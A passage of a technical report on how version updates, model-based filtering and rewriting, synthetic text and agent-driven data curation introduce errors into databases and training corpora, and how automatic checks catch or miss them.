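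Updates also affect models that score text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that mark essays. All five made the marking harsher or more lenient, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that agreement with the reference marks would stay about the same, but it clearly changed in four of the five. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so a team can't assume that the next update will resemble the last.

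When a pipeline keeps only the highest-scoring items, a new judge can change most of the selection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a judge of proposals, it gave 93% of them a single score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Picking 30% at random would have changed about 70% of the selection, so the new judge preserved little of the old ranking.

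Some updates have only a small effect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring releases, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. But as the Gemini example shows, equally accurate releases can still give different answers. A team may not even know an update has happened. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for labelling data with language models, warns that providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its identifier.

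### Records that a model cannot tell apart

Lost labels and unstated conventions leave records that look identical apart from their values. Manoj and colleagues measure this with the indistinguishable fraction, written Φ: the share of records that match another record in every recorded condition but differ from it in value. To compute it, they put records with identical conditions into groups and add up the sizes of the groups whose values disagree:

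Φ = (1/N) × Σ n(G) × c(G)

N is the total number of records and n(G) is the number in group G. The term c(G) is 1 if the largest absolute value in the group is more than 10% above the smallest, and 0 otherwise. The 10% margin allows for small differences between measurements.

Manoj and colleagues calculated Φ for the 232 Pockels records that their pipeline accepted in its latest run. Records had to share a material, a coefficient and a source paper to be in the same group. The value of Φ depended on which other fields also had to match.

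| Other fields that had to match | Φ | Approximate number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Every recorded condition and provenance field | 0.39 | 90 |
| Temperature, strain, wavelength, and whether the crystal was free or rigid | 0.47 | 109 |
| The inputs of a related modelling study | 0.54 | 125 |
| Temperature and strain only | 0.72 | 167 |

No training method can fix this, because a model's prediction depends only on its inputs. Suppose two records describe the same film at the same temperature, with no strain recorded, and their values are 30 and 90 pm/V. The model has to make the same prediction for both, so its two errors add up to at least 60 pm/V. A different training objective or different weights can only change how the error is divided between the records. A model that predicts a range could show that the value is uncertain, but it still couldn't match each value to its strain.

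The missing condition has to come from outside the existing records. Sometimes it is in the paper, and a better extractor can recover it. If it isn't, Manoj and colleagues suggest calculating new values from physics at known conditions. Collecting more records without their conditions can make the problem worse. In one case, a change to the extractor added records from a paper on bismuth ferrite, and the usable information from that paper fell to zero because nothing distinguished the new values.

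Φ has limits as a measure of quality. Two matching records may disagree because one value is wrong, and adding a field can split a group and lower Φ even if the new field's contents are wrong. Empty fields also count as matching, and many records here have them. By Datta's count, 50 of the 232 records have complete information on temperature and strain, 107 have part of it, and 75 have none. Φ is most useful for comparing batches with the same list of fields, where a sudden rise suggests that the pipeline has stopped recording something.

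### Fixing versions and rerunning a test set

The simplest defence against model updates is to pin the version, which means requesting a specific dated release instead of the provider's current one. Yao and colleagues did this for the VerifiedLab database of solar cells. Pinning works only while the provider keeps that release available and unchanged, so a team that needs the same model for years is safer with open weights it can store. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording both the model version and the prompt text.

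Rules need versions as well. Yao and colleagues keep their instructions in numbered documents, separate from the model, and issue a new number whenever a field definition, a tolerance or a decision rule changes. The log of each run stores the source document, the extracted value, and the versions of the rules and the model. If a rule later turns out to be wrong, the team can find the records it affected and reprocess them.

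Versioned rules can still be wrong. The VerifiedLab extraction instructions made some fields worse. The separate rules for checking values helped almost every open-weight verifier that Yao and colleagues tested, but they lowered accuracy on two fields because of defects that the next version corrects. A correction also creates drift if the team applies it only to new papers, because old and new records then follow different rules.

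*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends freezing a representative sample at the start of a project and rerunning it after every change to see how the labels are affected. Its example log tracks kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, between the model's labels and a human consensus. Kappa starts at 0.61. After a model update it drops to 0.58, which passes, and after a change in numerical precision it drops to 0.53, which triggers a warning.

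When a pipeline scores a fixed set of items repeatedly, any shift in the results must come from the pipeline or from random variation between runs. Scores on new data are harder to interpret, since a drop can mean worse data or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied this problem by simulating a silent change in scoring policy. It kept the same judge and scale but instructed the judge to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

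Teams should compare the answers item by item and field by field, because an unchanged average can hide changes that cancel out. Even then, a fixed test set covers only the reporting conventions in its own papers. If a new group of papers reports standard errors where the old ones reported standard deviations, the test results will not show the change.

### Testing each field's distribution

To catch changes in the incoming data, a team can compare each field between batches. Suppose a field is empty in 5% of the first 10,000 records and in 12% of the next 10,000, so the number of empty entries rises from 500 to 1,200. The population stability index, a common measure in credit scoring, compares the share of records in each category:

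PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a category's share in the first batch, q is its share in the second, and ln is the natural logarithm. The field has two categories, empty and filled:

- Empty: (0.12 − 0.05) × ln(0.12 / 0.05) ≈ 0.061
- Filled: (0.88 − 0.95) × ln(0.88 / 0.95) ≈ 0.005

The index is therefore about 0.07. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, classes anything below 0.1 as a "very slight change", so a monitor that follows this rule would raise no alarm. The empty rate would have to rise from 5% to about 14% before the index passed 0.1.

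A two-proportion test asks instead whether chance could explain the difference. It divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect if both batches had the same underlying rate:

z = (q − p) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p and q are the two empty rates, r is the rate in both batches combined (8.5%), and n₁ and n₂ are the batch sizes. The expected variation is about 0.0039, so z is 0.07 / 0.0039, or about 18. Values above 2 or below −2 are unusual if nothing has changed, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

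The two results differ because the index doesn't depend on batch size. With only 100 records in each batch, the index would still be 0.07, but z would be about 1.8, which chance could explain. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses this criticism of the customary limits and describes Yurdakul and Naranjo's replacements, which depend on the batch size and the number of categories. For two categories and two batches of 10,000 records, their limit is about 0.0008 at the usual 5% significance level, far below the 0.07 in this example.

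The two-proportion test has the opposite weakness. In batches this large, it would flag a rise from 5% to 5.7%, which may not matter. At the 5% level, a schema with 97 fields would also produce about five false alarms per comparison. The formula also assumes that records are independent, but records from one paper often share the same gaps. If each paper supplied ten records that were all empty or all filled, 10,000 records would carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The z value would then fall to about 5.6, which is still a clear signal, but a weaker change could lose significance. A sensible alarm therefore requires both strong statistical evidence and a change large enough to matter.

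An alarm could mean that the new papers report the quantity less often or that the pipeline has stopped finding it. To tell these apart, the team can run the first batch's papers through the current pipeline. If their empty rate also rises to about 12%, the pipeline has changed. If it stays near 5%, the difference probably lies in the new papers, which may omit the quantity more often or report it in a form the extractor doesn't recognise.

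Tracking how many fields are empty also doesn't detect changes in the values. If a new batch uses Voigt notation, its shear coefficients double while just as many fields are filled. Comparing typical values for the same material across batches can reveal the doubling, but an average over all materials may hide it if the mix of materials has also changed.

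## How models filter, rewrite and select training text

Models now decide which web pages enter a training corpus, reword many of them, write new ones and choose which collections to train on. A team can look for changes in a database by comparing batches column by column, because each column has a stated meaning, but ordinary text has no columns. Developers mostly judge the models' decisions by training a model on the resulting text and scoring it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The score can go up even if the text contains wrong facts or leaves out whole subjects.

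### How a small model filters billions of pages

To save compute, developers have a large language model score a sample of pages and then train a much smaller model to imitate its scores, as JD.com did with computer code. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the builders of the FineWeb datasets did this. A language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a linear regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to those ratings, ranked the rest.

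Other filters learn from examples of good text. DataComp-LM, an open project for comparing training datasets, used fastText, a fast classifier that scores a page mainly by the words and short phrases it contains. The examples of good text were high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers. The filter kept the top 10% of pages. A human-written page was therefore more likely to enter the corpus if it resembled a model's answer.

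Such a classifier cannot check facts. A page that gives the wrong year for a treaty contains almost the same words as one that gives the right year, so they get almost the same score. Filtering can remove spam and gibberish, but it lets well-written errors through.

A filter can also silently omit text. Suppose a large model scores pages in some dialect half a standard deviation too low (standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread). The small model learns this bias and applies it to the whole archive. In the invented example below, scores follow a bell curve and the dialect pages are as good as the others.

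| Share of other pages kept | Share of dialect pages kept | Dialect pages kept for every 100 that deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 62 |
| 20% | 9.0% | 45 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 37 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 24 |

The same small bias does more damage as the filter gets stricter, and Nguyen and colleagues report that pipelines often remove up to 99% of the pages they start with.

Fixed rules leave out good text too. The filter for C4, an older web corpus, dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad words", even if the page quoted the word to explain or condemn it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, discarded all documents longer than 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, because their method had to fit two documents into the model's input at once. This limit and some light cleaning cut their collection from 769 billion tokens to 482 billion, a 37%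 loss that had little to do with quality.

Anyone can work out what these rules remove by reading them, but a learned score has no such description, so checking what it removes requires reading a sample of the rejected pages. Published corpora usually contain only the accepted pages.

Benchmarks are a poor substitute for that reading. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on either the top 10% or the top 20% of the same pool, for the same number of tokens. The average score over 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.362 for the stricter filter and 0.363 for the looser one. The stricter filter discarded half of what the looser one kept, and the average would hardly change even if that half included the only good pages on some minor subject.

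### Rewriting the pages that filters reject

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to use text that filters normally reject. They started with web pages that had passed basic rules against repetition and spam but had not yet gone through a quality classifier. They gave each page to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and described the page as a draft by an AI assistant. They asked the model to identify the draft's purpose, plan a better version, and write it. A fastText classifier then selected the top 10% of the rewritten pages, and the team mixed these with the top 10% of the originals. About 82% of the rewritten pages in the mixture came from originals that the usual filter would have rejected.

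This rewriting goes further than paraphrasing. The instructions were to use details from the draft "whenever they are useful" and not to make the new version shorter, so if a page contains little information, the model has to fill the space from its own knowledge.

One published example began as machine-generated spam that mixed random words and names with search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The rewritten version is a tidy guide with three methods for putting a spreadsheet into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. The spam contained none of these steps, so nobody could check them against it.

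The error in a second example is harder to spot. The original was a clumsy article about surgery without blood transfusions, with Serbian search phrases about heart examinations scattered through it. These phrases strongly suggest that someone wrote the page to attract search traffic. The rewritten version reads like a sober health article. The model removed the Serbian phrases and added a claim that the technique lowers the risk of complications from transfusions. The claim is plausible, but readers can no longer see the search phrases and clumsy writing that would have made them suspicious.

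Rewriting hides these signs from later filters too. Nguyen and colleagues compared the quality scores of 10,000 pages before and after rewriting and found a rank correlation of only 0.179, on a scale where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. They take this as evidence that poor pages can become good training text. It also makes a high score after rewriting weak evidence that the source was good.

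Models trained on a mixture of filtered web text and rewritten text did better than models trained on filtered web text alone. For models with seven billion parameters, the average score over the 22 tasks rose from 0.420 to 0.445, and a general knowledge score rose from 0.513 to 0.543. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 23.4% to 26.6% on questions with one correct option. Smaller models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those trained only on filtered web text, so the benefit came from combining the two.

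The OneNote guide suggests that part of the gain came from Llama's own knowledge, which the smaller models then learned. The gain therefore does not show that the rejected pages held valuable information, though some probably did. Nguyen and colleagues tested the trained models but did not count the factual errors in the rewritten pages. They acknowledge that their method could add invented content, and suggest that future versions filter for truthfulness.

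### Writing new documents from seeds

Yang and colleagues did count errors, in text from a much smaller model. They used pairs of real documents on similar subjects to train a model with three billion parameters to write the second document when given the first. Then they gave it documents from the corpus as seeds for new ones. Given a seed with reviews of San Diego coffee shops, for example, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and an article comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

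They tested the method at two scales, one with 10 billion tokens of real text and 75 billion of synthetic text, and the other with 50 billion and 125 billion. A language model, which the paper does not name, then evaluated 10,000 documents of each kind. It first decided whether each document made checkable claims, set aside those that were mainly opinion or about private people, and judged whether the rest were accurate.

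| Documents | Not checkable | No error found | Factual error found | Errors among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic, smaller setting | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, larger setting | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% | 12.7% |

The last column shows the share of checkable documents that contained errors. In the smaller setting, nearly a quarter of the checkable synthetic documents contained an error. Training the model that wrote them on more real text roughly halved the rate, but it was still almost five times the rate for real text.

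The comparison between rows is more reliable than the rates themselves. The judge was given only the document and the definitions, with no reference material, so it could check claims only against what it had learned in training. It would miss any error it shared with the document, and it could reject a true claim that was new to it. A document counts once however many errors it has, so the rates don't measure the share of facts that are wrong.

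Many of the errors look like ordinary facts. One synthetic document, written as a news item dated 27 July 2022, reports that a brand of glue has received the Nordic Swan Ecolabel. It states that the label requires at least 50% renewable content, but the judge put the requirement at 20%. It also attributes the label to a Swedish agency instead of the Nordic Council of Ministers.

Errors like these vary from one document to the next, but a method that returns to the same source many times can repeat one mistake systematically. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the seed study's first author, describes such a method, EntiGraph. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each of 265 articles and short books, then wrote passages about how pairs and triples of them relate. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many.

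EntiGraph gives GPT-4 the source text with every request to discourage invention. A model trained on the resulting passages gained 80% of the accuracy improvement it would have gained from having the books available during the test. But if GPT-4 gets the relationship between two characters in a story wrong, the error can reappear whenever EntiGraph combines those two with a third.

### Why text with more errors can still raise test scores

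The error rates from Yang and colleagues count mistakes in the text, while the better truthfulness scores from Nguyen and colleagues come from testing a model after training. Errors and scores can both rise in the same experiment, as they did in the seed study. In the smaller setting, adding synthetic text raised average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks from 47.66% to 49.98%. Accuracy on trivia questions rose from 22.51% to 25.87%, even though the judge had found errors in 15% of the added documents.

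The choice of baseline explains part of this. Yang and colleagues were studying what to do when real text runs out, so their comparison model trained on the same 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times. By the twentieth repetition, a model has little left to learn from a page, and a new document with a few mistakes may teach it more. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of fresh real text gained 5.54 percentage points over the baseline, compared with 2.32 for the synthetic text.

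The errors were also diluted. Synthetic text made up 37.5% of the tokens in the smaller setting. If real and synthetic documents are about the same length, roughly 7% of the documents in the mixture contained an error, compared with 2% of the real documents. Most statements in those documents may still have been correct. An isolated mistake about a glue label is unlikely to affect a trivia test, and for well-known facts, many accurate pages outweigh a few wrong ones.

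The rewriting study used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, while the model that wrote the text in the seed study had three billion. Llama 3.3's error rate may well have been lower, so it would be a mistake to apply the 15% or 9% figure to rewritten web pages in general. A higher TruthfulQA score doesn't prove that the pages were accurate either, because the test covers popular misconceptions and is a weak check on details such as an obscure date or dosage.

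The two studies support using synthetic text when good real text is scarce, but they don't show that errors in the synthetic text are harmless. Average scores are least informative about rare facts, for which the corpus may contain one wrong statement and no correct one.

### Invented text in converted pages

A pipeline can also produce synthetic text unintentionally. Some training text comes from PDFs, and many PDFs are scans that contain only an image of each page. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can transcribe these scans one token at a time, choosing each token based on both the image and the words already written. If a line is blurred or cut off, the model can still predict a likely continuation from the earlier words, so it can produce a fluent sentence that was never on the page.

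Older character recognition tends to leave visible errors in the same situation, such as "rn" in place of "m" or a string of symbols, and a spelling check can find many of them. But an invented sentence is spelled correctly and fits its surroundings, and a quality classifier may even score it higher than an accurate but broken transcript.

A reviewer can catch invented text by comparing the transcript with the image, but only if the image is legible. To estimate how often models invent text, a team can take digital documents whose exact text it has, turn them into degraded images, and count the words in each transcript that don't appear in the original. These images should resemble the real scans, because a model may transcribe clean pages almost perfectly and still invent text on faded ones.

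### Agents that search for better data

Developers usually decide by trial and error which filters to use and how much of each source to include. Kang and colleagues built CURATION-BENCH to measure how well general coding agents can do this work. The benchmark fixes the starting model, the training recipe and the tests, so only the data can change.

In the main task, an agent chooses 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The agent writes a program to select the examples and submits the resulting dataset. Software then trains the model and reports its scores on eight benchmarks, and the agent revises its program, for a total of ten iterations. Before each training run, the software checks the dataset's format and size and looks for overlap with the test questions. These checks do not test whether the answers in the training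 examples are correct.

| How the examples were chosen | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 28.8 |
| At random, mean of ten runs | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| ARDS, a published method | 10,000 | 33.2 |
| ICONS, a published method | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| LESS, a published method | 10,000 | 33.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, mean of three sessions | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| The whole pool | 665,000 | 37.1 |

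Kang and colleagues conclude that agents can match strong published methods. Claude Code recovered 59% of the benefit of training on the whole pool with about 1.5% of the data. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 33.3, and agents using the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 33.2 and 32.8. But the agents received scores on the same eight benchmarks used to evaluate them, so part of their advantage may come from fitting those tests.

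The agents' records show that they searched narrowly. In one Claude Code session, the first iteration balanced the sources and left out examples without images, which gave a score of 33.06. Most later iterations only changed the share of each source. The last two improvements raised the score from 33.63 to 33.70 and then to 33.74. The scores of random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3, so gains this small may be due to chance.

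The same session shows how an omission can become permanent. In the third iteration the agent put back 500 text-only examples, and the score fell to 32.06. It discarded the change and did not try these examples again. The drop may have been real, but the agent excluded a whole category of data because of one training run. The eight benchmarks also would not have shown any loss in skills they didn't test.

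Across the Claude Code sessions, only 27% of iterations tried a new type of strategy, and 47% were shallow adjustments with a weak rationale. Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agent, assigned these labels. Giving the agent a list of strategies or a set of research papers broadened its plans but did not raise its best score. When Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method in every iteration, the share of iterations that tried a new type of strategy rose to 67%, and the best score reached 34.9, compared with 34.5 for ICONS using ten times as many examples.

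The winning strategy selected examples with high loss, meaning the model predicted their answers poorly, then removed those with the highest loss as probable noise. Difficult examples can teach a model a lot, but wrong answers are also difficult to predict. Removing the highest-loss examples gets rid of incoherent answers, but a plausible wrong answer may have a loss high enough to be selected and too low to be removed.

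### What an agent misses when it works from scores

Kang and colleagues used the same benchmarks to guide the agents and to grade them. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used separate tests for each purpose. Their agents searched Hugging Face, a public site for datasets and models, for data to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. After each of five rounds, an agent saw the model's scores on practice tests and could read the model's wrong answers. The final result came from hidden tests with different questions.

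For each run, Wang and colleagues took the version of the model that scored best on the practice tests and measured how much its score changed on the hidden tests. On average across five subjects and three starting models, Claude Code with Opus 5 gained 2.3 percentage points and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6, while CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 0.3. In seven of nine combinations of agent and starting model, the last round did not score best on the practice tests, so an agent that handed over its final model would often have delivered a worse one.

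In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agent finalized the training set without opening any complete entry. In one of these rounds, Codex downloaded 17,100 entries and trained on 25,908. It had seen previews and summary statistics, and the rules did not limit how many downloaded entries it could read. Thirty minutes per round is enough time to read a few dozen entries, though not thousands.

Scores can reveal a large mistake. In one Claude Code run, accuracy in mathematics fell by 20.1 points after the first round. The agent had picked short solutions to fit more entries into its token budget, but the starting model did better when it reasoned at length. In the second round the agent switched to long solutions, and accuracy recovered with a seventh as many entries.

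A smaller mistake may not show up in test scores. The medical practice test had 150 questions, so each answer was worth about 0.67 percentage points. On one starting model, repeated training runs with different random seeds mostly varied by one to three points on the hidden tests. If a few hundred medical entries gave the wrong dose of a drug, an agent that read only the scores, not the entries, could notice only if the error changed several answers on the test.

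A higher score can also mislead. The largest relative gain in the study was in medicine, where Claude Code raised a Ministral model from 23.65% to 38.46%. The original model often didn't end its answer with an option letter, so part of the gain came from learning the answer format. The hidden medical questions came from the same benchmark as the practice questions, so learning the format raised the score on them too. Only the hidden test for code came from a different benchmark.

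Each agent also tended to favour particular datasets. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs as the share of all datasets used in either run that were used in both. It averaged 24% for two runs of the same agent and 7% for runs of different agents, and it was no higher when both runs trained the same starting model. If many teams use one agent, the datasets it favours could therefore end up in many training sets, along with any errors they contain.

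For comparison, Wang and colleagues had a person review the entries an agent had found and choose which to use. The token budget, training and tests stayed the same. The table gives the average on the hidden tests across the five subjects.

| Starting model | Before training | Strongest agent | Person choosing from an agent's finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 26.9% | 32.2% | 39.1% |
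| Olmo-3-7B | 38.5% | 38.7% | 39.7% |

The person's selections worked much better than the agent's for Ministral, slightly better for another model and slightly worse for the third. Most of Ministral's gain came from mathematics, where it reached 65.67% with the person's selections and 34.64% with the agent's. In science, Qwen and Ministral scored lower after training on the person's selections than they had before. The experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from the reviewer finding wrong entries or choosing more suitable kinds of data.

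## Automatic checks and the errors they miss

An agent that trains on entries it has never opened relies on automatic verifiers to remove the wrong ones, as does a team with millions of records and time to read only a few hundred. Most of these verifiers are reference-free, meaning they need no known right answer. They compare an entry with its schema and source passage, physical laws, other papers, a trained model's prediction, or a language model's judgment. A database can use all of these checks, but a training corpus has no fields or units, so it depends mainly on language models.

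### Format, unit and source-passage checks

The simplest automatic checks use only a record and the passage it came from. Software checks that the label is on a permitted list, the unit has the right dimension, the required fields are filled, and the number appears in the passage exactly as recorded. It can also check whether parts of a record agree with each other. Manoj and colleagues store each value in their Pockels database as both text and a number, and comparing the two exposed values that were wrong by a factor of 100.

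These rules stop malformed records and many invented numbers, but not a number from the passage stored under the wrong material or label.

A strict rule can also throw away good data. Some papers write the Pockels coefficient as γ instead of r. After the team added a table of equivalent symbols, the pipeline recovered all five of one crystal's coefficients, which a literal reading would have discarded.

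### Physical limits and equations

Software can reject impossible values without consulting a second source. A drug carrier can't release more than 100% of its contents, and a crystal's symmetry forces some of its coefficients to be zero, such as r11 in indium phosphide. But the same material can have several crystal structures, each with its own list of permitted coefficients. If a paper doesn't state the structure, the software should hold the value for review instead of rejecting it.

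Limits only catch values that fall outside them. An equation that connects several values from one paper can expose an error of ordinary size. For potassium niobate, three of the extracted values should satisfy

e = 2 × d × c

Here d describes how far an electric field skews the crystal, c is the crystal's stiffness against that skewing, and e is the stress that the field produces. The pipeline had extracted e = 5.16 C/m² and c = 25 GPa, so d should be

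d = 5.16 / (2 × 25 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/V, or about 103 pm/V

The stored value, 10.73 pm/V, doesn't look wrong on its own, but it is smaller than the implied value by a factor of 9.6. It was one of the values whose unit label the pipeline had changed without converting the number. Multiplying it by ten gives 107.3, within about 4% of the implied value, so we can use the equation to find both the error and its likely correction.

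Measurements are uncertain, so the two sides of such an equation rarely match exactly. The software divides the mismatch by its expected uncertainty, and a result above 3 or below −3 means at least one value is probably wrong. Manoj and colleagues tested 16 equations on published constants for two crystals, and all 16 held. They then planted ten realistic errors, one at a time, and eight made at least one equation fail. Because a value often appears in several equations, seeing which ones failed helped to identify the wrong value. The two missed errors were a 10% slip and a number from a neighbouring table cell that barely affected the result.

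This was a favourable test because the published constants came from a fitting procedure that makes them consistent with one another, and because few papers report enough related quantities to form such equations.

### Agreement between papers

If at least three papers report the same quantity under the same conditions, software can look for values far from the rest. An average is a poor reference point because a large error pulls it away from the correct values. Manoj and colleagues use the median instead, and work with logarithms so that an error by a factor of ten has the same size for every material:

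z = 0.6745 × (y − m) / max(MAD, δ)

Here y is the base-10 logarithm of the reported value and m is the median of the group's logarithms. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from m. The minimum δ allows for ordinary differences between laboratories, so that a tight cluster of copied values doesn't make every other value look wrong. The factor 0.6745 makes z roughly comparable to standard deviations. The software flags values with z above 3.5 or below −3.5.

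If a flagged value differs from the median by a factor close to a whole power of ten, it probably has a unit or decimal error. The software then proposes a repair and keeps the original. The invented example below uses δ = 0.03.

| Five reports (pm/V) | Median | Values flagged | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29, 30, 31, 32, 300 | 31 | 300 (z ≈ 22) | 30 |
| 30, 31, 300, 300, 300 | 300 | 30 and 31 (z ≈ −22) | 300 and 310 |

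In the second row, two later papers have copied a wrong value from an earlier one. Three reports now contain the wrong value and only two are correct, so the software flags the correct ones and proposes replacing their values with the wrong one. Tracing the citations could prevent this, because the three matching reports would then count as one source. With only one or two reports, the method can't identify an error.

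### Prediction from the other records

When only one paper reports a value, software can compare it with a prediction from a model trained on other records in the database. The software splits the records into groups, predicts the values in each group with a model trained on the other groups, and divides each prediction error by the typical error. A value far from its prediction is suspect, because similar materials usually behave similarly.

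A check that compares each recorded value with a model's prediction also flags exceptional materials, which may be the most valuable ones in the database. When Manoj and colleagues ran this check on their 232 accepted Pockels records, it flagged 20, and about half of those were legitimate. Most of the legitimate ones described only one physical contribution to the coefficient, while the model had learned mainly from totals. The team therefore uses the score to decide which records people should review first, and never to delete a value. The check can also miss systematic errors, because a model trained on many records with the same mistake will predict that mistake.

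### What the checks caught in a production run

In the pipeline's latest production run, GPT-4o extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers. The checks accepted 414, held 215 for review and rejected 187. Each of the 402 values held or rejected could have several recorded reasons.

| Reason for stopping a value | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Damaged, missing or unrecognised label | 195 |
| Quantity outside the database's scope | 137 |
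| Value cited from another paper or given for comparison | 86 |
| Missing measurement condition | 27 |
| Quantity, label and unit don't match | 27 |
| Implausible size | 22 |
| Coefficient forbidden by symmetry | 20 |
| Damaged characters, or number not in the source passage | 17 |
| Not a measurement | 4 |

The 402 stopped values are not 402 errors. Out-of-scope values may be correct, and some of the unrecognised labels were only unusual notation.

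To find errors the automatic checks had missed, Manoj and colleagues compared 112 accepted values from three papers with hand-curated values. Of these, 64 matched in every field and 30 were demonstrably defective. The other 18 didn't fully match, but the team could not show that they were wrong.

The team then applied six reference-free checks to the same 112 values. One check extended the symmetry rules to every crystal class, because the production run had enforced them for only one class. Together, the checks flagged 29 values, including 21 of the 30 defective ones.

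| Kind of defect | Defective values | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a fixed rule or contradicted its own text | 13 | 13 |
| Right number, wrong coefficient label | 11 | 4 |
| Right number, wrong entry for whether the crystal was free or rigid | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong by a power of ten | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 21 |

The overall catch rate of 70% overstates how well the checks work. The first 13 values counted as defective because they broke rules that the checks test directly, so the checks were bound to catch them. The checks caught only eight of the 17 errors that the team found by comparison with the curated values.

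In seven of the nine missed errors, the number was correct but had a wrong label that symmetry permits. The other two were unit errors like the one in the example above, which the equation could not catch because the stiffness values it needed were missing or mislabelled. Five of the 29 flags were on correct values.

The three papers contain dense tables from older literature, and one is a scan. Manoj and colleagues treat the audit as a stress test and expect fewer defects in typical modern papers.

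### A benchmark in which every error is known

An audit of three papers is too small to compare the checks in detail, so Manoj and colleagues simulated a scientific literature in which they knew every true value. It covers 400 materials, each with six known characteristics. A smooth formula calculates each material's true property value from these characteristics, with a random adjustment specific to the material, typically about 30%, for what the characteristics don't explain.

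The simulated papers cover the materials unevenly, as real ones do. Just over half of the materials appear in only one report, while about 6% appear in more than ten. Reports of the same material differ by about 10% because of ordinary measurement variation. 40% of reports also include two other quantities whose product is the property, which allows an equation check.

The team then corrupted 15% of about 1,300 records and repeated the simulation ten times. The table gives the average performance of each check.

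| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 38% of unit errors | 100% |
| Equation | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between papers | 58% | 98% |
| Prediction from other records | 72% | 84% |
| All four combined | 81% | 85% |

The equation check missed most errors because most reports lacked the extra quantities it needed. Where it could run, it caught 82% of errors. Checking for agreement between papers caught no errors in materials with one or two reports, but 86% in materials with more than ten. The combined checks still caught 75% to 79% of errors in the rarely reported materials, mainly because of the prediction check.

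In a simulated database of 1,300 records, 195 would be wrong. The combined checks would flag about 186 records, of which 158 would be wrong and 28 correct. Removing all 186 would leave about 37 errors among 1,114 records, reducing the error rate from 15% to about 3%. The remaining errors would be harder to find than those removed, because the checks work best on errors that look unusual.

| Type of error | Relative frequency | Caught by the combined checks |
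|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or scale | 18% | 100% |
| Wrong value copied between papers | 16% | 78% |
| Related quantity stored under the wrong label | 14% | 96–98% |
| Misread digit or decimal point | 14% | 57% |
| Value from another material | 14% | 55% |
| Lost measurement condition | 12% | 96–98% |
| Invented value | 12% | 68% |

Precision depends on how common errors are. When only 5% of the records were wrong, precision fell to 55%, so nearly half of the flags were false alarms. The checks flag roughly as many correct records as before, but there are fewer errors to find. In data with no errors, the prediction check still flagged 4.5% of the records. A team that improves its extractor therefore has to adjust its checks, or a growing share of the records they remove will be correct.

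The percentages don't transfer to real databases. The team chose the mixture of errors to resemble its own project, but did not estimate it from that project. The simulated property also follows its six characteristics more closely than most real properties would, which favours the prediction check. That check's precision was 84% on the benchmark and about 50% on the real Pockels records. The benchmark is better evidence of how the checks rank and which kinds of error each one misses.

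### Language models as verifiers

A language model can check things that a formula can't, such as whether two phrases name the same procedure or whether a passage supports a claim. It needs the value or sentence to check, something to compare it with, and instructions.

Yao and colleagues, who built the VerifiedLab database of solar cells, tested verifiers on an easy task. Each verifier was given an expert's value and the generator's, and only had to decide whether the two meant the same thing. In production, a verifier usually has to find the right value in the paper first.

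The team wrote rules listing which chemical names, units and notations count as equivalent, and which differences, such as reversed ratios or reordered layers, rule out equivalence. Three commercial models agreed with experts on most decisions without these rules, and disagreed on only a few per thousand when given them.

Yao and colleagues then tested ten open-weight models from four families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, again using the decisions of OpenAI's o3 as the standard. In three families, the smallest model with the rules beat the largest without them. In the fourth, the largest model without the rules did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. When neither had the rules, the largest model was less accurate than the smallest in three families.

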